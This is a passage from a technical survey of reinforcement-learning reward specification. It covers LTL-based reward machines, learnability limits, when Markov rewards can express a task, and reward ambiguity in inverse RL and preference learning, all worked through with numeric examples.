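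Tasks such as G F gate are harder. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 for each visit to the gate. A robot that visits every 1,000 steps is certain to satisfy the formula and averages 0.001 per step. A robot that has a 50% chance of visiting every ten steps, and otherwise never visits, averages 0.05, so it scores higher despite failing half the time. Alur and colleagues prove that no reward machine that reads only the labels can handle this formula in every environment. They leave open whether a machine that also reads states and actions could.

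Le and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, answer yes for all ω-regular tasks. They first show that the reward needs memory. Suppose a car has to visit a petrol station exactly once. Under any Markov reward function, a car that visits once and then stays at home gets the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves home, because a single trip has no effect on the average. A machine with three states (no visits, one visit, more than one) solves this by giving a reward of 1 at every step while the count is one.

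For a general task, their machine rewards the agent for settling into a loop that satisfies the formula. A loop is a set of product states with one prescribed action in each. An agent that takes these actions never leaves the set and keeps returning to each of its states. The machine gives a reward of 1 at each step the agent spends in such a loop, and the rewards stop if the agent departs from the prescribed action.

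Which loops exist depends on which transitions are possible, and the designer doesn't know that either. The machine therefore uses the transitions observed so far, and when a new one occurs, an agent that has lost its reward gets another chance to earn it. The machine must store the automaton's state, whether the agent is still following the prescribed actions, and the set of all transitions observed so far. Storing this set makes the machine exponentially large. With two locations, two actions and a three-state automaton, there are 24 possible transitions and 2²⁴ possible sets of them, or about 17 million, though only a few would arise in a given environment. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, the machine needs only one more state than the automaton.

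The guarantee is that any policy with the highest average reward also satisfies the formula with the highest achievable probability. Write A(π) for the average reward of a policy π and P(π) for its probability of satisfying the formula. Le and colleagues prove two facts:

A(π) ≤ P(π) for every policy π, and

for every policy π there is a policy π′ with P(π) ≤ A(π′).

Together these imply that the best average reward equals the best satisfaction probability, and that a policy whose average reward is within ε of the best has a satisfaction probability within ε of the best. The second result matters because training rarely finds an exactly optimal policy.

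### A pass mark can still get lost

An optimality-preserving translation ranks the right policies highest but may misrank the others. If Alice's pass mark is 0.9, the first inequality in Le and colleagues' translation guarantees that any policy with an average reward of at least 0.9 passes. But a policy with a lower average reward may also pass, so this inequality alone doesn't separate the passing policies from the failing ones.

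Suppose a robot must keep visiting a gate that it can reach by two routes. Once the robot has tried both, the machine prescribes one of them. Three policies then have the following results.

| Policy | Probability of satisfying the formula | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the same route | 1 | 1 |
| Tosses a coin each time to choose a route | 1 | 0 |
| First takes a shortcut that strands it half the time, then always takes the same route | 0.5 | 0.5 |

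The coin-tossing robot keeps visiting the gate forever, but eventually it takes the route the machine doesn't prescribe when nothing new is left to discover. After that, it receives no more reward. It passes and receives 0, while the robot that takes the shortcut fails and receives 0.5. The translation therefore does not give a separating reward, even though it identifies the optimal policies correctly.

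The reverse problem is that no policy may be good enough. On the icy road, even the policy most likely to satisfy ¬crash U goal fails Alice's 99% standard. She can discover this by directly estimating the probability that the policy satisfies the formula. Adalat and colleagues estimate this probability from fresh runs of the finished policy, and accept the policy only if a confidence interval for the probability lies on the right side of the threshold.

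### What finite training can guarantee

Even with a correct translation, an agent has to learn from a limited number of attempts. The usual standard is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, and after a certain number of samples, the learned policy must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. That number may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

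Yang and colleagues proved that an algorithm can give such a guarantee for an LTL formula, using a reasonable number of samples, if and only if the formula is finitary. A formula is finitary if every trajectory satisfies or violates it within a fixed number of steps, the same for all trajectories. "Reach the goal within 500 steps" is finitary, but F goal, G ¬crash and ¬crash U goal are not.

The proof that other formulas fail uses pairs of environments that are hard to tell apart. Suppose a robot in a hall presses one of two buttons at each step. In one environment, the first button moves it to the goal with probability p, the second moves it to a pit with probability p, and otherwise it stays where it is. In the other environment, the buttons are swapped. A robot that always presses the right button is certain to reach the goal eventually, and one that always presses the wrong button is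 certain to end up in the pit.

Until the robot has left the hall at least once, the algorithm can do no better than guess. Yang and colleagues show that it needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

samples. For a failure probability of 10%, this is about 1,600 samples when p is 0.001 and about 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Whatever number of samples the designer allows, some value of p makes it too small. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on environments like this one, and the number of samples they needed rose steeply as p fell.

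A better translation can't remove this limit, because it comes from the task. Limit-average rewards have no PAC guarantee either, but Le and colleagues prove that an algorithm can learn in the limit. Their algorithm solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more accurately than the last. With probability 1, every policy it produces after some stage is optimal, but no one can tell when it has reached that stage.

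*Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) gets a similar result without any reward. PAC guarantees become possible once the smallest non-zero transition probability is known. The algorithm isn't given this number, so at stage k it uses 1/2ᵏ as its guess, and also as its tolerance and failure probability. Suppose the smallest probability is 0.001 and the best policy beats every other simple policy by at least 0.01. The guess is then low enough from stage 10 onwards, and the tolerance is small enough from stage 7. The chance that any stage from 10 onwards returns a suboptimal policy is therefore at most 1 in 512.

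Le and colleagues prove that the policies' values converge and that the policies themselves are eventually optimal. Palasamudram and colleagues overlook the second result when they criticise the earlier work for showing only the first. Their main advance is to relate the stage at which the policies become optimal to two properties of the environment, which makes it easier to see why some environments take longer. The learner doesn't know either property, so it still can't tell when to stop.

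### Changing the task to make it learnable

One response to these results is to set a deadline, which makes the formula finitary. In the hall with two buttons, suppose p is one in a million and the robot has 500 steps. Even with the right button, the robot then reaches the goal with a probability of only 0.0005, so every policy is within 0.0005 of the best. The algorithm can therefore meet its guarantee without learning which button is right. Setting a deadline is reasonable if the task has one, but it is little use to someone who wants the robot to arrive eventually.

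A finite horizon can also change what a formula means. Alur, Bastani and colleagues (2023) point out in *Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* that on finite traces, G F a and F G a both mean that a is true at the last step. On infinite traces, G F a requires a to be true infinitely often, while F G a requires a to be true at every step from some point on.

Another remedy is to build discounting into the logic. F_λ a has the value λⁿ if a first becomes true at step n, so sooner is better. G_λ a has the value 1 − λⁿ if a first becomes false at step n, so a late failure is better than an early one. The value of "a and b" is the lower of their two values. Every formula in this logic has a PAC guarantee, because events in the distant future have little effect on its value. If all the operators use the same λ, a reward machine with ordinary discounting can express the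 formula exactly. If they use different values of λ, the best policy may need unlimited memory.

With discounting, the formula no longer describes quite the same task. Under F_λ goal ∧ G_λ ¬crash with λ = 0.99, a car that reaches the goal at step 20 and crashes at step 200 scores the lower of 0.82 and 0.87, which is 0.82. A car that reaches the goal at step 100 and never crashes scores the lower of 0.37 and 1, which is 0.37. The first car scores higher, even though the undiscounted formula accepts only the second.

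Alur, Bastani and colleagues also consider a contradictory formula, which requires an agent both to stay in a place for ever and to leave it eventually. Under ordinary LTL, every policy has value 0. Under the discounted version with λ = 0.99, the best policy, with a value of about 0.5, is to stay for 69 steps and then leave. A designer who wrote such a formula by mistake would get a plausible-looking policy and no sign of the error.

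Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, give a general condition that explains why discounting helps. A rule that scores infinite trajectories is continuous if, for every tolerance ε, there is a number of steps H after which the rest of the trajectory can change the score by at most ε. Every continuous rule has a PAC guarantee on the number of samples needed. If a program can also compute the score to any desired accuracy, the guarantee covers computing time as well. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

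A reward of 1 for reaching the goal, discounted by γ = 0.99, meets the condition. If the agent hasn't reached the goal after 459 steps, the rest of the trajectory can add less than 0.01 to the return. The formula F goal doesn't meet the condition, because a trajectory that hasn't yet reached the goal can still score 0 or 1, however long it has lasted. The paper uses the condition to prove PAC guarantees for discounted reward machines and for two other objectives that researchers had proposed as substitutes for LTL. Those guarantees hold for fixed discount factors. Agreement with the original formula generally requires the discount factors to approach 1, and the number of steps that matter then grows without limit.

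Another approach keeps the undiscounted formula but restricts the tasks and environments. In *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives*, Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2026) study agents that learn in one continuous run and are never reset. They argue that discounting suits such agents badly because it favours the near future and because learning becomes slow and unstable as the discount factor approaches 1.

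Kazemi and colleagues require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that no finite sequence of events can violate the formula. G F gate qualifies, because a robot that has neglected the gate for a year can still go back to it. Under these conditions, the best achievable probability of success is either 0 or 1. They construct a reward machine that keeps every state of the product reachable, so that learning from average reward converges to an optimal policy. In their experiments, learning converged reliably, including on tasks where earlier methods failed. Like the other results for infinite tasks, this one holds only in the limit.

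The formula ¬crash U goal does not qualify, because a crash before the goal violates it permanently. Kazemi and colleagues observe that putting F in front of any satisfiable formula produces one that does qualify. But F(¬crash U goal) requires only that, from some point on, the car reach the goal without crashing. A car that crashes on the way, is repaired and then drives safely to the goal satisfies it.

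## Whether a Markov reward can express the task

For some tasks, no Markov reward is adequate, although all four definitions of adequacy assume that a suitable reward exists.

Abel and colleagues proved that for each of three kinds of task (a set of acceptable policies, an order on policies and an order on trajectories), there is at least one pair of an environment and a task that no Markov reward function realises. The theorem doesn't imply that every environment has such a task, although Abel and Ho informally restate it that way. The charging dock is a counterexample to the stronger claim. Its only deterministic policies are "always go" and "always wait". Rewarding only going realises the task of going, rewarding only waiting realises the task of waiting, and a reward of 0 everywhere realises the task that accepts both.

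### Two rooms and two colours

Abel and colleagues' main example has two states and two actions. Suppose a robot walks back and forth between rooms A and B and shows a red or a green light in each. The colour doesn't affect where the robot goes. Alice wants different colours in the two rooms, so she accepts the policies red-green and green-red (the colour in A comes first) and rejects red-red and green-green.

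Let n_A and n_B be the discounted numbers of visits to the two rooms, which are the same for every policy. Then

U(red-green) = n_A r(A, red) + n_B r(B, green),

U(green-red) = n_A r(A, green) + n_B r(B, red).

The sum of these utilities contains each of the four rewards exactly once. So does the sum for the two failing policies, and therefore

U(red-green) + U(green-red) = U(red-red) + U(green-green).

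If both acceptable policies had higher utility than both failing ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no Markov reward separates the two pairs. This rules out range realisation as well as the stricter equal realisation.

Abel and colleagues add that changing the transition probabilities or the discount doesn't help. A standard fact about MDPs explains why. From any policy that isn't optimal, a series of changes, each to the action in a single state, leads to an optimal policy without ever lowering utility. Under a separating reward, a series that starts at an acceptable policy can't pass through a failing one. But red-green and green-red differ in both rooms, and each policy that is one change away from them fails. (If both were optimal, the policies that combine their choices would be optimal too.)

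The same argument shows that no Markov reward can express a simple grid task, in which a robot must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The four acceptable policies differ from one another in every square.

Abel and colleagues also give a less troubling example. Alice accepts one policy and rejects another that differs only in a state neither policy reaches. No reward can separate the two, but the agent behaves identically under both, so she loses nothing by accepting both.

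### Separating the visit counts

The two-room argument is a special case of a general test in Miura (2023), *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*. The test uses the convex hull of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures, which is the set of all their weighted averages, and the convex hull of the failing policies' occupancy measures. For finite sets of policies, a separating reward exists if and only if the two hulls have no point in common.

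Suppose a reward separates the policies. Because utility is linear, every average of acceptable policies has a utility of at least L_r and every average of failing policies has less, so the two hulls share no point. Conversely, if the hulls don't meet, a plane fits between them, and the direction perpendicular to the plane gives the reward.

In the two-room task with γ = 0.9, the hulls meet in the middle:

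| Policy | A, red | A, green | B, red | B, green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green (accepted) | 5.26 | 0 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Green-red (accepted) | 0 | 5.26 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Average of the accepted policies | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| Red-red (rejected) | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 | 0 |
| Green-green (rejected) | 0 | 5.26 | 0 | 4.74 |
| Average of the rejected policies | 2.63 | 2.63 | 2.37 | 2.37 |

If a robot tosses a coin before it starts to choose between two policies, its occupancy measure is the average of theirs. So a task has no separating reward exactly when some lottery over acceptable policies has the same occupancy measure as some lottery over failing ones.

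The earlier requirement that a car arrive on at least 90% of trips and crash on at most 1% fails this test. Tossing a coin to choose between the two failing policies from that example (89% arrivals with no crashes, and 98% arrivals with 2% crashes) gives 93.5% arrivals and 1% crashes, which meets both limits.

The test also shows that if Alice accepts only one deterministic policy, some reward separates it from any finite set of policies with different visit counts. This is because every deterministic policy is at a corner of the polytope, and a corner is never an average of other points in the polytope.

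### When every randomised policy counts

Many learning algorithms search among randomised policies, of which there are infinitely many. In that setting, a success threshold leaves the designer almost no choice of reward.

Suppose each attempt has a fixed number of steps and the state includes the step count. Suppose also that the success probability p is a linear function of the visit counts, as it is when success is a transition the robot can make only once. Alice accepts a policy if p is at least c, where c lies strictly between the lowest and highest success probabilities that any policy attains. One point for success is a separating reward, since it makes utility equal to p. Every other separating reward must have the form

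U = k + α(p − c), with α > 0.

The proof uses the fact that any average of occupancy measures belongs to some randomised policy, here called a mixture. Every policy whose success probability is exactly c is acceptable. Suppose two such policies, x and y, had different utilities, with U(y) > U(x). We could then mix into y a small share of a policy that succeeds less often. The mixture would fail, because its success probability would be just below c, but if the share were small enough, its utility would still be above U(x). This is a contradiction, because a failing policy cannot have higher utility than an acceptable one. So all policies with p = c have the same utility, k.

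Now take any policy a with p(a) > c and any policy b with p(b) < c. A mixture with a share λ = (c − p(b)) / (p(a) − p(b)) of a succeeds with probability exactly c, so its utility is k:

λU(a) + (1 − λ)U(b) = k.

Rearranging gives

(U(a) − k) / (p(a) − c) = (U(b) − k) / (p(b) − c).

The left side doesn't depend on b and the right side doesn't depend on a, so both equal a constant α that is the same for all policies. It is positive because a must beat b.

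Here, a reward that separates policies at one pass mark must rank all of them by success probability, so it also separates them at every other pass mark. The designer therefore can't rank acceptable policies in any order she likes, which the threshold was supposed to allow. The utility gap is always zero. She also can't penalize time unless the average penalty is a linear function of the success probability. This is why no failure penalty was large enough for the laundry robot if faster policies could miss the pass mark by arbitrarily small amounts.

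With infinitely many policies, disjoint hulls are necessary but not sufficient. Suppose Alice accepts all policies above 90% success, rejects all those below, and uses crash risk to decide at exactly 90%. The acceptable and failing sets can then both be convex and disjoint, but no reward separates them, because the same mixing argument shows that an acceptable policy at exactly 90% can't earn more reward than a failing one at 90%.

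### Finding the reward with a linear program

For a finite environment with known transition probabilities, Abel and colleagues' linear program can find a suitable reward or prove that none exists. The only failing policies it needs to include are the "fringe", those that differ from some acceptable policy in exactly one state.

The algorithm computes the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy and each fringe policy. The rewards are the unknowns, and every comparison between policies is a linear inequality in them. In the two-room task, both failing policies are in the fringe, and a margin of ε requires

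U(red-red) + ε ≤ U(red-green) and U(green-green) + ε ≤ U(green-red).

Adding these and using the earlier equality of sums gives 2ε ≤ 0. The largest margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Comparing acceptable policies with fringe policies is enough because of the single-state improvements described above. Suppose every acceptable policy beats every fringe policy. Then some optimal policy must be acceptable, since otherwise a series of improvements from an acceptable policy would have to leave the acceptable set through the fringe, where utility is lower. Any failing policy can be improved step by step until it reaches that optimal policy. The series enters the acceptable set from a fringe policy at least as good as the original failing policy. Every acceptable policy beats that fringe policy, and therefore beats the failing one too.

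The program as printed tests for equal realisation. The proof in the paper's appendix leaves out the equations that make acceptable policies tie and uses only the inequalities between every acceptable policy and every fringe policy. Those inequalities test for range realisation, so the method covers both definitions.

Abel and colleagues prove that the running time is polynomial. This means polynomial in the size of the environment and of the list of acceptable policies, and the list can be very long. An environment with |S| states and |A| actions has |A| to the power |S| deterministic policies, which is 81 for four states and three actions but about 3.5 billion for twenty states and three actions. A short description such as "arrive on 99% of trips" gives no shortcut, because the algorithm needs the list. (The paper's bound on the size of the fringe, |A| times the number of acceptable policies,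 also leaves out a factor for the states. With four states and three actions, each policy has eight neighbours. The time is still polynomial after this correction.)

The result also requires that rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only the rewards 0 and 1, deciding whether any reward function satisfies a given list of comparisons between policies is NP-hard, so no efficient general method exists unless P = NP. The proof encodes the standard logic puzzle of making each variable true or false so that every clause, such as "x or y or z", holds.

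In the encoding, the agent makes one choice and then lands at random in an end state with a reward of 0 or 1. Each variable has two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to either with equal probability. Alice requires this action's utility to be strictly between 0 and 1, so exactly one of the two end states has reward 1. The clause "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three "true" states with equal probability. Its utility must be above 0, so at least one of them has reward 1. So any reward function that satisfies all the comparisons solves the puzzle. This proof is about orders on policies, so it doesn't settle the question for sets of acceptable policies.

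### How common the problem is

Abel and colleagues tested random tasks to see whether inexpressible ones are rare. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, γ = 0.95 and random transition probabilities. They varied six properties, including the number of states, the discount and the number of acceptable policies, and drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each data point.

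In nearly all cases, some of the sets had no suitable reward. Range realisation was possible clearly more often than equal realisation. The share of expressible sets fell when there were more acceptable policies, and fell most when those policies differed more from one another. The argument about single-state changes helps explain this, since two policies drawn at random from the 81 differ in exactly one state only a tenth of the time.

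The experiment shows that the problem isn't confined to contrived examples, but it doesn't measure the share of practical tasks affected, because random sets of policies don't represent what designers want. People usually accept policies because they have similar results, which probably makes their tasks easier to express than random ones.

Abel and colleagues also trained an agent with a reward from their linear program, on the four-by-three grid with a goal and a fire. The agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious: next to the fire, the agent had to move in a safe direction and rely on a slip to make progress. With the designed reward, it quickly learned one of these policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it learned something close to them but not identical, because that reward favours slightly different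 behaviour.

### Several rewards, each with a minimum

Several planes may separate acceptable policies from failing ones when one plane can't. Miura uses several reward functions, each with its own lower bound, and counts a policy as acceptable if it meets every bound. Suitable rewards and bounds exist if and only if no failing policy lies in the convex hull of the acceptable ones. This condition is weaker than the one for a single reward function, which also depends on the convex hull of the failing policies. In the worst case, the designer needs one reward function for each failing policy.

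For deterministic policies, the condition always holds unless an acceptable and a failing policy have identical visit counts, because each failing policy's visit counts are a corner of the set of possible visit counts and can't be an average of the acceptable policies' counts. Two reward functions are enough for the two-room task. The first gives 1 for each red light and requires a discounted return of at least 2. The second gives −1 for each red light and requires a discounted return of at least −8. The discounted number of red lights must therefore be between 2 and 8. With γ = 0.9, the acceptable policies have 5.26 and 4.74, while red-red has 10 and green-green has 0.

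A robot that tosses a coin to choose the colour at every step has exactly the average visit counts in the table, so it satisfies any bounds that both acceptable policies satisfy. If Alice rejects this randomised policy because the robot often shows the same colour twice in a row, no number of Markov rewards and bounds can express her task.

The car that must arrive on 90% of trips and crash on at most 1% is an easier case. One reward is 1 for each arrival and the other is −1 for each crash, and their averages per trip must be at least 0.9 and −0.01. But an ordinary algorithm maximises a single number, so the designer has to use an algorithm made for constraints.

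*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* proves that a single reward can reproduce the whole order that several rewards give to randomised policies only if that order comes from a weighted sum of the original utilities. This is because each utility is linear in the visit counts, so if a policy's rank depends only on the utilities U₁ to U_k, a single utility that reproduces the ranking must be a linear combination of them. A single reward therefore cannot rank policies by the worst of their utilities, or by the number of thresholds they meet.

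A Markov reward can't express even a single threshold in this sense. If all passing policies tie and all failing policies tie, the utility would have to jump at the pass mark, and a linear function can't do that. A reward of one point for success still separates the two groups, because separation lets better policies earn more. Whether a reward can express a 90% success rate therefore depends on whether Alice insists on being indifferent between all policies above 90%.

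### Risk and unused options

The same paper considers designers who dislike risk. Suppose one policy always returns 5, and another returns 11 half the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher expected return, 5.5, but many people would choose the first. Economists often model this preference by applying a function that flattens out, such as the square root, to each return before averaging. The first policy is then worth √5 ≈ 2.24 and the second 0.5 × √11 ≈ 1.66.

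No new Markov reward can produce a return equal to the square root of the old return. The paper proves that if two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order and γ is at least 0.5, one return must be an affine function of the other (a positive multiple plus a constant). The square root isn't affine, and neither are the other standard risk-averse functions.

Raising a total from 0 to 5 adds 2.24 to its square root, but raising it from 5 to 10 adds only 0.93, so the reward for the same step would have to depend on how much the agent had already earned. In an environment where only one route leads to each state, the state determines that amount, and a suitable reward may exist. But the designer would need to know the environment in detail, and the reward might not work in another one.

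What the paper calls modal tasks present a different difficulty, since they concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, a robot can obey "always be able to return to the start" without ever going back. In any given environment, an ordinary reward can express this task, because the designer can work out which states have no way back and penalise them. But the transition probabilities determine which states those are, so in general no single reward works in every environment.

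A task that no Markov reward can express may still be learnable. The paper cites specialised algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk-averse objectives and some modal tasks.

### Other ways to state an objective

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they proved whether the first can produce every ranking of policies that the second can, in every finite environment. They found that the 17 can't be put in a single order from least to most expressive. The table lists some of their limits.

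| Objective | How it scores a policy | A ranking it can't always produce |
|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted return | Different colours in the two rooms above the same colour |
| Reward machine | The same, with finite memory | One in which a tiny change of policy makes a sudden difference |
| LTL formula | Probability that the formula is true | A strict order of three deterministic policies when nothing is random |
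| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward per step | One that depends only on early steps |
| Any function of the trajectory | Expected value of the function | Indifference above a probability threshold |

Suppose the charging-dock robot goes with probability q at each step and otherwise waits. The formula "eventually reach the dock" has probability 0 when q is zero and probability 1 for every q above zero. Discounted utility can't jump like this. With the reward from the original example and γ = 1/2, the utility at q = 0.001 is only about 0.002. But that reward still separates the robots that will reach the dock from the one that never will, because only the robots that will reach it have utility above zero. As with the 90% threshold, the reward meets the threshold definition but not the stricter one.

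When nothing is random, an LTL formula can't put three policies in strict order. Each policy produces one trajectory, and the formula is either true or false on it, so only two scores are possible.

One of the 17 objectives applies an arbitrary function to a policy's expected return. It can score every policy that succeeds at least half the time as 1 and the rest as 0, which is impossible for an objective that takes the expected value of a trajectory score. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive objectives are intractable in general, but they don't study how hard each one is to optimise. Some of their results also depend on unrealistic resources. One objective needs a separate reward function for every combination of state, action and next state, or 400 reward functions with ten states and four actions. They consider only policies that depend on the current state, so some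 of their results may not hold for agents with memory.

### Putting the history into the state

Adding information to the state removes some of these limits. In the two-room task, the state can include the colour the robot showed in the previous room, with a reward of 1 whenever the new colour is different. With γ = 0.9, the two acceptable policies have a utility of 9 and the two failing ones have 0. According to Bowling and colleagues, Abel and others resolved this example in 2022 with a procedure that constructs new states.

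If the state includes the whole history, preferences no longer have to satisfy the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. One can fairly object, then, that many inexpressibility results reflect a poor choice of state. A designer who can change the state should first ask what information it lacks.

A reward that depends on the full history is harder to learn from. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) puts the number of possible histories of length H on the order of (|S| + |A|)ᴴ. With ten states, four actions and a length of 20, this is about 8 × 10²². An agent that treats each history as a separate state almost never sees the same state twice, so it can't learn from repetition. For this reason, Abel and colleagues doubt that rewards based on the full history are a reasonable target for learning.

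A Markov reward can often express a task once the state includes a short summary of the past. Suppose a robot serves two owners, one who discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step and one who discounts them by 0.99. After 20 steps, a reward counts for 12% of its original value to the first owner and 82% to the second, so the right compromise in a given state depends on when the robot gets there. In the setting that *Consistent Aggregation* studies, adding one number per objective to the state is enough.

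For risk-averse objectives, the missing number is the reward earned so far. *Regret Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that an agent can use this total in place of the full history. *Policy Gradients for Cumulative Prospect Theory in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar result, that a policy based on the state and the total can reproduce the probabilities of states and totals that any history-based policy gives. Without discounting, the square-root objective then has a simple reward. If the robot has earned z so far and the next step adds r, the new reward is

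√(z + r) − √z.

These differences add up to the square root of the final total. But the total can take many values, so the state space may still become much larger.

The designer also has to know what to add to the state. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) gives the example of a robot that earns a reward for bringing coffee only if someone asked for it earlier and hasn't yet received it. The standard way of extending the state requires complete knowledge of the environment and the reward, so the paper develops algorithms that learn the missing features from experience. With reward machines, the designer specifies a finite memory by hand. *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025) notes that these machines generally can't express tasks that need counting, and extends them with a richer language.

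A larger state also allows new policies, which Alice has to judge. Once the robot remembers the last colour, it can repeat that colour in room A and change it in room B, so that every other pair of lights matches. Alice didn't specify in her original task whether this is acceptable.

Letting the reward depend on the past doesn't help with the car that must arrive on 90% of trips and crash on at most 1%. The coin toss between the two failing policies is acceptable, so a separating reward would have to give it a higher utility than either policy. But under any such reward, the utility of the coin toss is the average of the two policies' utilities, so it can't be higher than both.

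## Whether fit to demonstrations or preferences shows that a reward is adequate

A designer who can't write a suitable reward, or list the policies she would accept, can often give examples. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an algorithm infers a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. In preference learning, it infers one from people's comparisons between pairs of attempts. The designer can then check how well the reward agrees with the data, but good agreement may not show that the reward captures the task.

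### What counts as a good fit

The oldest measure for demonstrations is a margin. Write U_r(E) for the average return of the demonstrations E under a reward function r. As Zhou and Li describe it, classical IRL chooses r to maximise

U_r(E) − max_π U_r(π).

If the demonstrations represent the expert's policy exactly, the margin is never above zero, and it equals zero when the expert is optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) uses the same distance, between the expert's utility and the highest utility under a reward, as a graded measure. The smaller the distance, the more compatible the reward is with the demonstrations. This distance, called the expert's shortfall here, is the expert's regret.

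Other methods assume the expert usually picks the better option. A common version makes the probability of each option proportional to the exponential of its utility. The algorithm then searches for the reward that makes the demonstrated choices most likely.

Adversarial methods train a classifier, the discriminator, to tell the expert's actions from the agent's, and train the agent to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. The fit is perfect when the discriminator does no better than chance. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) applies a similar idea to language models. Its discriminator separates expert text from the model's own using a small set of hand-chosen features, and its score serves as the reward. *IR$^3$* (2026) instead trains a reward to pick out an already aligned model's response from a group in which the other responses come from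 a baseline model.

For preferences, the usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred attempt gets the higher return. Training normally uses the exponential model again, so that a person prefers an attempt with return G₁ to one with return G₂ with probability

e^G₁ / (e^G₁ + e^G₂).

### A good fit without separation

The zero reward fits any demonstrations perfectly by the first measure, because every policy has utility 0 and every expert is therefore optimal. But it does not separate successful policies from failing ones.

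It is only the simplest case of reward ambiguity. Lazzati and colleagues point out that infinitely many rewards make an expert's behaviour optimal, however many demonstrations there are. They call the set of these rewards the feasible set. In the driving example, suppose a safe trip earns 10, parking earns 0 and a crash earns c, and the expert never crashes. The expert is optimal for every c up to 10. But under Alice's limit of a 1% crash risk, only values of −990 or below separate acceptable from failing policies on the dry road. More demonstrations wouldn't narrow the range of c, because none of them would contain a crash.

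Likelihood rules out the zero reward, under which the expert would choose at random, but the ambiguity remains. Suppose the car has three options and the expert always picks perfect driving.

| Reward | Perfect driving | Parking | Crashing on one trip in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe trip 10, parking 0, crash −50 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| Safe trip 10, parking 4, crash −90 | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Under both rewards, the probability of the expert's choice is 1/(1 + e⁻⁶ + e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.9975. The rewards fit equally well, but only the first ranks a failing policy above an acceptable one. Likelihood depends on how far the rejected options fall below the chosen one, so swapping the rewards of two rejected options doesn't change it.

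When the reward comes from a discriminator, a perfect fit can even bring back the zero reward. Once the agent copies the expert exactly, the best discriminator outputs 50% for every step either of them takes, so using that output as the reward gives every such step the same value. Zhou and Li describe how adversarial inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by learning a reward equal to the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities. But the demonstrations still don't constrain this reward for actions in states the expert never reaches.

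Preferences between single attempts have a similar limitation. Every negative crash value puts safe trips, parking and crashes in the same order, so −50 and −990 are both 100% accurate. In principle, the odds of each choice could distinguish the two values, because under the exponential model they depend on the difference in return. But with a crash value of −50, a person would prefer the crash to the parked car with probability e⁻⁵⁰, about 2 in 10²². No realistic number of comparisons could distinguish that from the even smaller probability at −990.

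Comparisons between whole policies constrain the reward much more. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) introduces these comparisons as a type of feedback, and each one becomes an inequality between the two policies' utilities. If Alice judges parking at least as good as driving with a 1% crash risk, c must be −990 or lower. This one judgment settles a question that any number of crash-free demonstrations would leave open, because Alice is now describing part of the task herself.

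People can also prefer a state because of where it leads rather than for its own reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves that, when they do, a reward can minimise the preference-learning loss and still have an optimal policy that fails badly. The paper's example has three states. To illustrate with numbers, suppose a robot earns 0 at home, −1 at each time step in a queue and 13 when it is served, after which it returns home. Each attempt to join the queue from home succeeds with probability 0.1. In the queue, the robot can either move forward and be served or stay where it is.

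The best policy keeps going round and earns an average true reward of 1 per step. A robot in the queue has long-run prospects 10 higher than one at home, and a robot being served has prospects 12 higher than one at home. If people compare states by these prospects, the learned reward is 0 at home, 10 in the queue and 12 while being served, up to an added constant. Under this learned reward, staying in the queue forever averages 10 per step and going round averages about 1.8, so the robot stays in the queue, where its true reward averages −1 per step.

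### Separation with a poor fit

The reverse also happens, because a real expert is rarely perfect. Suppose the expert arrives safely on 99.5% of trips, which Alice accepts.

| Reward | Expert's utility | Highest utility | Shortfall | Separates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Crash −50 | 9.7 | 10 | 0.3 | No |
| Crash −990 | 5 | 10 | 5 | Yes |

Only the last reward is adequate, and it has the worst fit. A heavier crash penalty means the expert's rare crashes reduce its return more, so an algorithm that minimises the shortfall will select a lighter penalty.

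The shortfall grows with the scale of the rewards, so we might divide it by the full range of utilities. For both non-zero rewards this gives exactly 0.5%, the expert's crash rate. This removes the bias towards light penalties, but the measure can no longer distinguish the two rewards.

Lazzati and colleagues also define a feasible set of rewards for experts whose shortfall lies between two known limits. With limits of 1 and 5, the −990 reward stays in the set and the other two drop out. But multiplying the −50 reward by ten raises the expert's shortfall under it to 3, which returns it to the set even though its ranking is still mistaken.

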